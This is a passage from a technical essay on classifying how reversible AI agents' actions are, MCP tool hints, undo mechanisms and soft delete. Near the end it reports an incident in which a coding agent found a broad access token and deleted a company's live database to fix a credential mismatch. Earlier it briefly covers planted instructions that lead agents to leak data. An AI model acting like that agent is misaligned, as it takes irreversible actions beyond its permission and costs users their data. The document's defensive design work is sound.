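Software needs the details of an action to apply such rules. A "send email" command includes the recipients, so software can check them, but a click on the Send button consists of only two screen coordinates. If every action without a known class counts as R4, an agent that works through the screen would have to stop at nearly every click. To avoid this, either a program must read the window and work out what the click will do, or the app must give the agent that information.

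### Simpler schemes, and some that are less simple

Many systems use two classes. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot, and irreversible if it can't. Deleting a file from a remote store that the software doesn't control is therefore irreversible, even if the store's owner has a backup. *Cordon* (2026) similarly separates local changes, which it can roll back, from externally visible effects, which it must delay, audit or compensate for. Two classes are easy to apply, but they group a hotel booking with free cancellation with a leaked password, even though the booking is much easier to undo.

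A common scheme adds a middle class, compensatable, between reversible and irreversible actions. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines four classes algebraically. Here, exec(a) is the effect of action a on the world, ∘ means "after", and id leaves the world unchanged.

- An *idempotent* action doesn't change the world, as when an agent reads a file. Their formula is exec(a) ∘ exec(a) = exec(a).
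- A *reversible* action has an exact inverse a⁻¹, so that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) = id. Creating a file and deleting it again is an example.
- A *compensable* action has no exact inverse, but a further action leads to a state that is acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- An *irreversible* action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost.

The formula for the first class includes actions that the verbal definition excludes. Deleting a file satisfies the equation, because deleting it twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but deletion still changes the system's state. The class is better understood as "read-only".

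The definitions come from database research. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described *sagas*, which are long transactions made of steps, each with a compensating step to run if a later one fails. Zhai and colleagues use the definitions to argue that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits its flexibility. If a user changes her mind halfway through a task, the agent can easily undo reversible steps, can offset compensable ones with extra work or expense, and can't fully satisfy her if an irreversible step conflicts with the new request. A more capable agent would face the same limit once it had sent an email. Only different tools would have helped, such as a booking service that offers cancellation.

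They also define a task's reversibility ratio, the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and use it to estimate how many actions in a run will be hard or impossible to undo. That estimate only works if agents use all their tools about equally often, which they don't. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude assess about a million tool calls made through its public API, and Claude rated 0.8% as irreversible. By contrast, 21.5% of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's collection are in R4. The definitions and samples differ, but it seems clear that agents mostly read and edit, and only occasionally send anything.

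Other researchers doubt that a single scale is enough. Trofimov and Novikov name five properties that matter when a task fails partway, including whether an action has an inverse, whether repeating it is safe, and when its effect becomes visible outside. These properties vary independently. For example, adding one to a counter is easy to reverse, but retrying after a lost connection may add one twice. *Atomix* (2026) uses two of the five properties, sorting effects by whether the system can compensate for them and whether it can hold them back.

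*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), a study of phone apps by researchers at Apple and the University of Washington, gives the most detailed description of screen actions. The researchers started with three levels of reversibility, but twelve specialists in workshops found these too crude, and the final version has five. A user can undo an action instantly, in several steps, in several steps within a time limit (some messaging apps allow two minutes to retract a message), in a way that depends on the stage of a process, or only with outside help. Separate categories cover the action's effect on other people, whether the user can check that it worked, and what remains after it is reversed, such as the edit history of a shared document or a confirmation email about a cancelled order.

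The number of classes a designer needs depends on how many different ways the software will respond to them. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a distinct policy for each of their five classes. But by default their program asks for approval at R2, R3 and R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to existing permissions, so it effectively has two classes. The finer levels are useful if an organization sets different rules for them, or if the person approving an action can learn from them what recovery would involve.

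### The hints in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents already receive rough labels through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and the application where the user works with the agent, known as the host, calls them. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool.

| Hint | Question | Assumed answer if missing |
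|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | If it changes something, can the change destroy and not only add? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties or systems? | Yes |

None of the hints indicates whether an action can be undone. Moving a file to the trash is destructive but easy to reverse, whereas sending an email only adds something and can't be undone. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the hints also provide no way to declare a compensating action or to indicate that a host can hold an effect back.

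Use of the hints is patchy. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry. Of these tools, 26.0% had no hints, or 47.2% if one publisher that accounts for nearly half of the tools is excluded. The destructive hint was present on 65.8%, but it doesn't apply to read-only tools, and only 12.9% of tools had one that applied.

Hosts make little use of them either. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference to whether the user had to approve an ordinary call. Yao and colleagues calculate that if every host asked for approval unless a tool's hints marked it as safe, the share of pairings of an application with a destructive tool that run without approval would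 drop from 60.7% to 5.4%. For harmless tools, the share that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

The protocol's developers never meant the hints as guarantees. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post explains that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so hosts must distrust hints from servers they don't trust. A tool's risk also depends, according to the post, on what else the agent can do in the same session. Searching a mailbox is harmless by itself but becomes dangerous if the agent has also read a web page with planted instructions and can send data out.

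### What the evidence shows

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, placing 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. To compare these classifications with the hints, they translated the hints into the same classes. Read-only tools became R0, and other tools that deal with the outside world became R4. The remaining tools, which stay within a closed system, became R3 if destructive and R1 if not, so no combination of hints yields R2.

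The two labels differed for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared, or 24.5%. The translated hints were stricter in 85 cases and more lenient in 33. If a host required approval for tools labeled R2 or higher, the choice of label would change whether the agent needed approval for 61 tools. For 20 of them, the hints would let the agent proceed without the approval required under the registry label.

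Most of the overall agreement comes from tools that only read, so it overstates how well the hints match the registry on tools that change something. Of the 178 compared tools that change something according to the registry, the hints gave the same class for only 83. But the registry's labels are not definitive, because they are drafts written and audited with AI assistance.

The only human check on the registry's ratings was weak. Sufi, a co-author, reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed in batches. He rated 148, and 75 of his ratings matched the registry's. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this isn't independent agreement. The results are still informative. The review confirmed 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but only one of 31 in R1. It moved the other 30 up, half of them to R2. An agent can use R1 tools to change things without asking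 first, and whether a tool belongs in that class depends on facts that its description often leaves out, such as who else might see the change.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested the classes on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from AgentDojo, which tests agents against planted instructions, and from a set of simulated customer-service tasks. For each action, they computed whether the agent would have had to stop and ask under two rules: a plain read/write rule, which requires asking before every change, and a *session guard*. The session guard uses the classes, but once an agent has read data, the guard also treats any action that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list.

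| Rule | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard stopped eleven more attack actions than the read/write rule and asked nine more questions, which is an excellent trade, but all eleven depend on treating a visit to a web page as a way to leak data. In the last row, which drops that assumption, the guard stops no more attack actions than the read/write rule and asks almost as many questions. So the gain comes from tracking where data can go. The five levels themselves stopped no additional attacks and saved users few questions, probably because R1 actions, the only changes the guard allows without asking, were rare in these runs.

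The 29 attack actions also don't cover every successful attack, because Waghmare and Sufi couldn't tie the success to a particular action in 18 of the 47 runs where attacks succeeded. Since these were recordings, nobody knows what the agent or the user would have done after a pause.

### Who should set the label

The developer of a tool knows what it does, but not whether the customer has backups or who reads the shared calendar. The organization that runs the agent knows these things or can find out, so it makes sense for the developer to declare a cautious base class with conditions for lowering it, and for the organization to confirm which conditions hold. The declaration should specify which state the tool changes, how to restore it, and how long that remains possible, in enough detail to test.

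Software can also work out part of the label. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, describes a system in which every tool is made up of known kinds of effect, such as writing files or using the network. Each kind has a limit on how far the system can undo it, and a tool gets the limit of its least reversible effect. A developer can declare a tool less reversible than that limit, but the system won't start if the tool is declared more reversible. A kind of effect counts as reversible only if there is a mathematical proof that undoing it restores the earlier state. The proof covers a model of the effect and assumes that the real file system behaves like the model.

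L3M then makes an exception for actions whose reach a person has limited in advance, for example to one named code repository. The agent may take these actions without review even if nobody can reverse them. That may be a reasonable policy, but it again blurs permission and recovery, because an action labeled "tame" may still be impossible to undo.

A specialist can instead write the labels by hand, as in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026). For each tool in a field such as airline bookings, the specialist records what would reverse it, how confident they are in that judgment (w, up to 1), and what share of the value a compensation would lose. Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action from the current state of the database. An exact reversal scores w, and a compensation scores w × (1 − loss). The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring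 step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. For example, if the specialist is 90% confident about a cancellation that loses 30% of the fare, the score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so POLAR blocks the booking.

A score preserves the difference between a small fee and a large one, which a class like R2 hides. But assigning a score also takes judgment, and strict blocking can lower task results. Across six models and three fields, POLAR improved task results in eight of eighteen combinations. Most of the weaker models did better on airline tasks, while the strongest model's score fell from 0.660 to 0.541. These results measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they don't show whether the blocked actions should have been blocked.

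Agents might estimate reversibility themselves. *Computer Control by Agentic Systems with World Models of User Interfaces* (Hartmann and Carbune, 2025) proposes training an agent to predict whether an action is reversible and to think harder before one that isn't, but it reports no results. In the phone study by Zhang and colleagues, models from 2024 chose the right reversibility category 47% to 67% of the time. They also tended to exaggerate the overall impact of actions. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing an empty calculator history as significant. The task was hard for people too, since two trained annotators agreed on the reversibility category in only 55.5% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the overall level of impact.

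Newer models do better at the easier task of judging from a tool's code whether it could do irreversible damage, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Yao and colleagues gave this task to GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Two people then labeled a sample of the tools, and they agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In the other five cases, the models called the tool destructive, while the people considered it reversible or harmless.

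Those models could read the source code. A working agent often sees only the screen, which may not show whether the trash is switched on or whether a colleague has already opened the file. The agent may also have misread the task or be following planted instructions, and in those cases its estimate matters most and is least reliable. A sensible rule is to let the agent's estimate raise an action's class but never lower it.

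### Reversibility and severity

A reversibility class doesn't measure how much harm an action does. Emailing "thanks" to a colleague is as irreversible as emailing her salary to the whole company. If an agent deletes a private calendar entry for a court deadline, the user can restore the entry exactly, but restoring it doesn't help if the user notices the deletion after the deadline.

Anthropic scored risk separately from reversibility, on a scale from 1 to 10. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7. The riskier action is the more reversible one here. Reading a record would be R0 because it normally leaves the record unchanged, but nobody can recall a reminder that people have read. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would therefore interrupt its user about the reminders and open the medical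 records without asking.

Waghmare and Sufi don't offer their classes as a replacement for severity limits or authorization. Whatever an action's class, an organization still has to decide which records an agent may open, how much money it may spend and how many people it may write to at once.

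## Build undo that preserves later work

Undo for agents has to remove the agent's change without removing what people have done since. In most desktop programs, undo reverses the latest action. That works well when one person edits one document and notices an error at once, but people often discover an agent's errors later. Suppose an agent rewrites a paragraph of a shared plan on Monday, a colleague adds two pages on Tuesday, and the user notices on Wednesday that the paragraph is wrong. Restoring the version from before the agent's edit would recover the original paragraph but delete the colleague's two pages.

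### Three ways to build undo

Many applications keep a *command history*, which stores each command as two operations, one that carries it out and an inverse that reverses it. Undo runs the inverse, which often needs information that the command destroys. For example, the inverse of "delete this sentence" is "insert this sentence here", so the program has to store the sentence before deleting it.

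A *snapshot* is a copy of the whole state, and undo puts the copy back. This works without a record of what happened in between, which is an advantage after a bug or a runaway script. But undo reverts everything the snapshot covers, including changes that other people have since made for good reasons.

The third method is *replay*. The program keeps an old state and a log of every operation since then. To remove one operation, it returns to the old state and reruns the log without that operation. In *User recovery and reversal in interactive systems* (1984), Archer, Conway and Schneider treated a whole session as a script that the user can edit. After an undo, the document should look as if the edited script had run from the beginning.

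### Linear and selective undo

The familiar undo command is *linear*, because it goes back through the history one step at a time. Berlage (1994), in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects*, points out that a linear history, however long, doesn't let the user undo one command without also undoing every command that followed. If the third of ten commands was wrong, undoing it also removes the seven good ones after it. *Selective* undo removes only the third.

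Berlage objected to earlier selective undo schemes because an old action may make no sense in a new state. For example, "paste into the selected cell" depends on which cell was selected at the time. His mechanism makes a reversing copy of the old command and runs it in the present state, as a new command. The result can differ from removing the old command from the script and replaying the rest. Suppose an agent renames "Budget" to "Budget final", and a colleague then duplicates the file as "Budget final copy". Replaying the script without the renaming would also change the duplicate's name, to "Budget copy". Running the inverse now restores only the original's name. The colleague would probably prefer this, since it leaves her file alone.

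A little algebra shows when selective undo is safe. Let s be the state before the agent's action a, and let b be a colleague's later action. The current state is b(a(s)), and the state we want is b(s), in which only the colleague has acted. Running the inverse now gives

a⁻¹(b(a(s)))

If a⁻¹ and b *commute*, meaning that their order makes no difference to the result, we can swap them:

a⁻¹(b(a(s))) = b(a⁻¹(a(s))) = b(s)

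If an agent changes the color of a heading and a colleague then makes a correction on page five, the two actions commute, meaning their order doesn't affect the result, so undoing the color change leaves the correction intact. But if the agent adds a row to a table and the colleague fills it in, the actions don't commute, and undoing the agent's action deletes the row along with her figures.

### Why shared documents make undo harder

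In *Giving undo attention*, Abowd and Dix (1992) studied editors in which several people work on a document at the same time. Earlier formal models of undo had covered only single users. With two users, it is not obvious whose change undo should reverse. Suppose one person edits a sentence, another person edits a different one, and the first then presses undo. *Global* undo reverses the latest change by anybody, which is the second person's. *Local* undo reverses the first person's own latest change. Most people would expect local undo, but it is a form of selective undo, so it has all the same difficulties with later actions.

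An agent adds another editor to a document, even when only one person owns it. If the user presses undo to correct a typo while the agent is editing in the background, a global undo may remove the agent's last edit instead. Likewise, an agent that sends the undo shortcut to fix its own error may delete the sentence the user has just typed.

The program also has to find the right place to apply the undo. Suppose an agent inserts the word "not", with a space, at character 40 of a document. The stored inverse is "delete four characters at position 40". If a colleague then adds a 25-character sentence at the top, the agent's word moves to position 65, and the stored inverse deletes the wrong four characters. The program must either adjust the positions in its history whenever someone types or give each piece of text a permanent identifier.

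Sometimes no adjustment helps, because two people have changed the same words. Prakash and Knister (1994), in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, built selective undo into DistEdit, a toolkit for group text editors. Their framework lets users reverse their own changes individually, but a conflict with someone else's change may prevent an undo. This limit is sensible for agents too, because stopping to ask the user is only a nuisance, while guessing can destroy work without anyone noticing.

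### A three-way merge, worked through

A *three-way merge* is a practical way to undo one edit to a text while keeping later ones. It compares the text before the agent's edit, the text just after it, and the current text. In this example, an agent changed the day of a meeting, and a colleague later changed the lunch arrangements.

| Paragraph | Before the agent | After the agent | Now | Merged result |
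|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We meet on Tuesday. | We meet on Thursday. | We meet on Thursday. | We meet on Tuesday. |
| 2 | Lunch is in the canteen. | Lunch is in the canteen. | Lunch is at the Greek place. | Lunch is at the Greek place. |

The program takes the version just after the agent's edit as its reference and goes through the text paragraph by paragraph:

- If the current paragraph is the same as the reference, nobody has touched it since the agent did, so the program uses the version from before the agent. This restores "Tuesday".
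- If the agent's edit left the paragraph alone, the program keeps the current version. This preserves the Greek place.
- If both the agent and someone else changed the paragraph, and the current text differs from the original, the program leaves it as it is and asks a person.

The third rule would apply if the colleague had changed the first paragraph to "We meet on Thursday at ten." The program can't determine whether she wants to keep the time, the day or both. Real merge tools follow the same logic but usually compare lines instead of paragraphs.

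A merge only compares text, so it can succeed and still leave a document that makes no sense. If the colleague had added a third paragraph saying "I have booked a room for Thursday", the merge would keep it and also restore "Tuesday". She wrote her paragraph because of the agent's error, but the text doesn't record that. It would therefore be wise to show the user the merged result before saving it, at least when someone has edited the document after the agent.

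### Testing recovery on files

Waghmare and Sufi compared a three-way merge with two simpler ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file. One restored the whole saved copy, and the other restored it only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit. In each test, after the agent's edit, either nothing happened, someone edited a separate paragraph, or someone edited the same line.

| Later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
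|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In a separate paragraph | Erases the later edit | Changes nothing and defers to a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Changes nothing and defers to a person | Changes nothing and defers to a person |

Restoring the whole copy erased the later edit in all eight tests that had one. A restored file can therefore match the original exactly, and pass a simple test of recovery, even though a colleague's work has disappeared. The eight tests covered two situations, each repeated on four files that differed only in their characters and line endings, and the outcome follows from how the method works, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people lose work this way.

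The edits in these tests came one after the other. Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens if a colleague saves her work while the merge is running. In real use, the program would have to check the file's version again at the moment of writing.

In a further set of tests, the system couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it withheld the agent's edit.

### Leftovers and losses in Git and SQLite

Programmers' tools have some of the best recovery features in ordinary software, so Waghmare and Sufi also tested Git and the small database engine SQLite. They ran sixteen scenarios, each with two sets of test data.

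In Git, a soft reset moves the branch back one commit and leaves the files alone. After an ordinary commit by the agent, this restored everything the researchers measured. But when a contributor had committed something after the agent, the reset removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on disk. As with global undo, the reset reversed the latest change even though it wasn't the agent's. Checking first whether the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this reset and kept the contributor's work in the history.

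The soft reset also failed when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge. It restored the branch and the files but not the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress, so the next commit would not record the merge. Undoing an unstage could also lose the user's work. Git lets users select, or stage, only some of the changes in a file for the next commit. If the agent unstaged such a file, adding it again staged the file's whole current version and lost the user's selection.

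In SQLite, the agent created a table and the recovery step deleted it. This restored the database for a plain table, but when the table numbered its rows automatically, it left behind an empty internal table that SQLite had created to keep count. The leftover table is probably harmless, but it means that deleting a table does not exactly reverse creating it. A worse failure occurred when someone had added a row to the new table in the meantime. Deleting the table erased that row, and the database again looked just as it had before the agent started.

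The best result came from a *conditional inverse*, a reverse update that applies only if the row still contains what the agent wrote. Waghmare and Sufi built it from old values they had saved. They could not use SQLite's own rollback command because the database had already committed the agent's updates by the time the tool reported back. If the agent had changed a price from 40 to 45, for example, the inverse would be "set the price to 40 if it is still 45". The inverse restored the old value when nobody else had changed the row, and it left other rows alone. When someone had since changed the same row, the inverse did not apply and the newer value remained.

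### Drafts in closed browser tabs

Agents often close tabs, and browsers offer a kind of undo for this. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into five kinds of editor on a test page, closed the tab, and reopened it with the browser's built-in command.

| How the page keeps the draft | Chromium 158 | Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Full draft | Full draft | Empty |
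| Text box saved for the tab's session | Full draft | Full draft | Empty |
| Text box saved on the computer after every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text box saved once, after the first edit | Full draft | Full draft | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, not saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Typing the page's address into a new tab worked much less well, restoring a full draft only where the page had saved every change on the computer. Recovery therefore depends on the method as well as the browser, and an agent that closes a tab by accident should first try the browser's command for reopening it.

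The table isn't a fair comparison of the three browsers, because the researchers operated Safari through its ordinary windows and the other two through automation without a visible window. Each cell also rests on only two short drafts. The row for the rich-text editor is the most useful to a designer. These editors, which allow bold text and links, are common in webmail and content systems, and none of the browsers recovered an unsaved draft from one. Many real sites save drafts on their own servers, which the experiment didn't cover. If a site doesn't save drafts, its developer can't count on the browser to recover them.

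### Sagas: a compensating step for every step

So far, each undo has concerned a single file, table or page. A task such as arranging a trip involves several systems, and no snapshot covers all of them. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, dealt with a similar problem in databases. A long transaction traditionally locks the data it uses until it finishes, so that nobody else sees a half-finished result. If it takes hours, everyone else waits. A saga divides it into short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which releases its data when it is done. With C₁, C₂ and so on as the compensating steps, the system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

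T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if the work stops after step j,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then can't find a rental car, it cancels the hotel first and then the flight. The order matters because a later step may depend on an earlier one. An agent that has created a folder and moved files into it must move the files out before it deletes the folder.

Other people can act between the steps, so a compensating step must not simply restore old values. Garcia-Molina and Salem use the example of an airline's count of reserved seats. Suppose 40 seats are reserved. The agent books one, which makes 41, and then another customer books one, which makes 42. To cancel the agent's booking, the system should subtract one, which commutes with the other customer's addition and gives 41. Setting the count back to the stored 40 does not commute with that addition, and would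 remove the other customer's reservation from the count.

Compensation has another advantage in databases. Suppose a second transaction has read data that the first one wrote. If the database erases the first transaction, it may also have to cancel the second, and then any others that relied on the second. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, present compensation as a way to undo the first transaction without this cascade. The drawback is that the later work stays in place even if it was based on an error, like the room that the colleague booked for Thursday.

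A compensating step can itself fail, for example because a file it needs no longer exists. Running it again would probably fail the same way. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing a second version of the step that achieves the same result another way, or letting a programmer repair the step by hand. They call manual repair inelegant but practical, and point out that the saga holds no locks in the meantime, so nobody else has to wait.

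Some actions have no good compensation. "Sagas" gives the example of a transaction that fires a missile. For a letter, it proposes sending a second letter that explains the problem, and for a check, a message telling the bank not to pay it. These remedies work only if someone reads the second letter or stops the payment in time.

### An email store that could rewind

In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) of the University of California, Berkeley, applied snapshots and replay to a whole email server. They wanted to protect administrators from their own errors, to which earlier studies attributed roughly 20% to 50% of system outages. Suppose an administrator misconfigures a spam filter and notices a day later that it has discarded legitimate mail. Restoring yesterday's backup would remove the filter, but it would also erase the mail users have received since then and undo their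 filing and deletions.

Their system recovers in three steps:

1. *Rewind.* The storage system puts the server's entire disk state, including the operating system, back to a time before the error.
2. *Repair.* The administrator corrects the filter or makes any other change, such as installing a different version of the mail software.
3. *Replay.* The system runs the users' recorded operations again on the repaired server, so yesterday's mail now passes through the correct filter.

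Rewinding uses snapshots because a faulty server may have damaged its data in ways that no inverse operation was designed to reverse. Replay has to rerun the later operations, because copying later data back onto the disk would overwrite the repair.

To record the operations, Brown and Patterson placed a program called a proxy between the users and the mail server. It turned each request into a record called a *verb*. The thirteen kinds of verb included delivering and deleting a message. A verb records what the user asked for rather than what the server did, because the server may have done the wrong thing. The standard protocol for reading mail often refers to messages by their position in a folder, which can change, so the proxy gave every message a permanent identifier. The same code carried out the verbs in normal use and during replay, so any bugs in it were likely to show up before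 an emergency.

#### Mail that users had already seen

Replay can change what users have already seen. For example, the corrected filter may remove a message that someone read yesterday. The system therefore recorded a short fingerprint of whatever the server had shown each user and compared it with the result during replay. It ignored changes in message order, and it ignored additional messages since users expect new mail. If a message was missing or different, the system added a message to the mailbox that apologized and explained the change. If replay was supposed to add a message to a folder that no longer existed, the system created a replacement folder inside a special folder called "Lost&Found".

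Users also make decisions based on what they see. Someone might have deleted a message after reading text that replay has now altered. The system couldn't determine why she deleted it, so as a precaution it would cancel later operations that depended on the altered message and destroyed or overwrote data, tell the user, and let her decide again. Unlike a three-way merge, this design accounts for such dependencies, but it can only track those that pass through the mail server.

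If an outside sender had received notice that the faulty server rejected their message, they might already have phoned instead. Replay therefore did not deliver a message once its sender had received a final rejection. To leave time for repairs, the system sent a provisional notice immediately and delayed the final one, typically for four hours.

#### What it cost

Brown and Patterson measured the costs on a simulated load equivalent to the daily peak of an internet provider with 10,000 users.

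| Cost | Result |
|---|---|
| Added time per session | From 62 milliseconds for an empty delivery session to 484 for the median reading session |
| Log size | About 0.45 GB per 1,000 users per day |
| Time to rewind | 9 minutes 50 seconds |
| Replay speed | 8.8 operations per second, compared with 6.7 arriving at the peak |

A 120 GB disk, a normal size at the time, could hold about three weeks of logs for all 10,000 users. This estimate excludes useless data written because of a bug, which more than doubled the actual log's size. Rewinding was slow because the system copied old files forward to keep the later snapshots. The storage device's own restore command took about eight seconds, but it destroyed those snapshots, so an administrator could not have reversed the undo.

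Replay was the system's weak point because it ran at only 1.3 times the peak arrival rate. Half an hour of peak traffic took about 23 minutes to replay, and during that time new mail waited and users could view their mailboxes but not change them. Computers are much faster now, but users also produce more operations. Brown and Patterson thought the real measure of the system's value was whether administrators used it well, but they did not test this.

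The design worked partly because nearly everything users do with email passes through two standard protocols, so one proxy could record it all. A desktop agent has no such gateway. It might edit a spreadsheet through the screen, move files from the command line and change a calendar through an API. The log should still record requests, but an entry like "delete message 4821" is more useful than "click at 412, 688", because the button may have moved by the time the log is replayed. The log should also include the agent's actions as well as the instructions it was given, since the same instruction can lead to different actions.

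### Undoing hundreds of edits across several apps

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a product launch from March 12 to March 19. The agent changes a calendar, a planning document and a spreadsheet, creates a folder and writes to the venue. A day later, the user learns that the launch should have stayed on March 12. Each app may have its own undo command, but none can reverse the whole task. Any change the agent made from the command line is probably missing from the apps' histories. And if an app limits its undo history, a few hundred edits by the agent may have pushed out the user's own edits.

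The user needs one command that undoes the launch task. Each change needs a task label so that the software can find them all later. The software also needs a record of who made each change. When agents work through the user's own account, as they often do, a document's version history shows the user's name on both the user's edits and the agent's. Without a separate label for the agent, selective undo can't identify which edits to remove.

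The software should also save the inverse of each action when the action runs. In Sagas, each step had to name its compensating step and supply the necessary details before the database made the original step permanent. For an agent, the record would contain the old value, the value the agent wrote and a permanent identifier for the object. Asking the agent a day later to put everything back is much less reliable, because it would have to work out the old values from whatever remains in its context. The table shows possible records for the launch task.

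| Agent's change | Saved inverse | What has happened since | Result of undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the calendar entry to March 19 | Set the date to March 12 if it is still March 19 | Nothing | Date restored |
| Changes the date in the planning document | Merge with the earlier version | A colleague has edited another paragraph | Date restored, colleague's edit kept |
| Changes the date in a spreadsheet | Set the cell to March 12 if it still says March 19 | A colleague has changed it to March 21 | Left alone and reported |
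| Creates a folder for the new date | Delete the folder if it is empty | A colleague has put a contract in it | Left alone and reported |
| Emails the venue | None, but a correction is possible | The venue has replied | Reported, with a draft correction |

The result protects everyone's work but leaves the calendar and the spreadsheet with different dates. A better procedure would check all the conditions first and show the user this table before changing anything. She could then ask her colleague about March 21, or decide that correcting the remaining entries by hand is simpler. The preview also guards against confusion. *Reflections on Undo* describes undo in the text editor Emacs as often erratic for users who did not fully understand it, and those users were working in only one program, while this task involves both a calendar and a spreadsheet. The agent should also save the current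 state before undoing a whole task, so that the user can reverse the undo.

Zhai and colleagues tested a different approach, for users who change their minds while the agent is still working. Their program looks for the earliest action that has a lasting effect, such as a booking, and conflicts with the new request. It returns to the point just before that action, reverses or compensates for everything the agent did from that point on, and lets the agent continue. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as those from starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

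This is linear undo applied to the agent's own work. It makes sense mid-task, because the agent's later steps often build on earlier ones. But the tools were simulated and the theory doesn't account for a colleague editing the same data, so we can't infer how well the method would preserve later work. The published procedure also reverses actions from oldest to newest, whereas sagas reverse them from newest to oldest, which is safer when actions depend on each other.

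A complete undo has to include what the agent remembers. If the user restores the launch date to March 12 everywhere else but the agent's saved notes still list March 19, the agent may change the calendar back to March 19 the following week. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that keep information from one session to the next, including memories, permissions and open commitments. It classifies 435 works, mostly from 2023 to 2026, and finds much more research on storing and retrieving this information than on correcting or removing it. It describes rollback as "the rarest capability".

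The 435 works include benchmarks, theoretical papers and studies of memory, and Ding and colleagues describe the collection as a map of a chosen area, not a full census. It therefore can't show how many commercial agents offer undo, but it suggests that designers who want to undo an agent's memories along with its edits will find few existing systems to copy. They could start by labeling each saved note, like each edit, with the task that produced it. Undoing the launch task would then also remove the note about March 19.

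## Delay or stage actions that undo cannot reverse

Software can often delay an irreversible effect so that the user has time to prevent it. It can keep a deleted file on disk for a month, hold an email in the outbox, or hold a batch of changes until someone has reviewed them.

Delaying some of these actions inconveniences the user much less than delaying others. A deleted file disappears from her folder at once, so she hardly notices if the service waits thirty days to destroy the data. When she sends an email, she usually wants somebody to read it soon, so the service can't hold most emails for weeks as it can deletions.

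### Soft delete

With *soft delete*, a service marks data as deleted and hides it, but keeps it for a fixed *grace period* before destroying it. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on running large online services, describes three layers of this. First, users can restore things themselves from a trash folder, which in Gmail keeps messages for 30 days. Second, when a user empties the trash, the service can soft-delete the contents so that support staff can still recover them. Third, after an application deletes data, a cloud storage system can keep it for up to a few weeks, during which the storage provider can still reach it but the application can't. Google calls this third layer *lazy deletion*.

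The trash mainly protects against users' errors, and the deeper layers mainly protect against programmers' errors. Agents make both kinds, because they operate applications as users do and also write scripts. Google found that its worst sudden deletions happened when developers changed deletion code, especially for batch jobs, without knowing the existing code well. A coding agent that has just opened a project is often just as unfamiliar with its code.

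Version history is a poor substitute for soft delete. At Google it helped with some corrupted data but not with most accidental deletions, because some products remove an item's history along with the item.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the company's test environment. When the agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The volume held the live database, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

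Railway engineer Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, a string that works like a password, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account, although Railway also issues tokens limited to a single project. The agent used the token to send a single command, volumeDelete, to Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately with no way to undo it. The same action had a 48-hour grace period on Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems.

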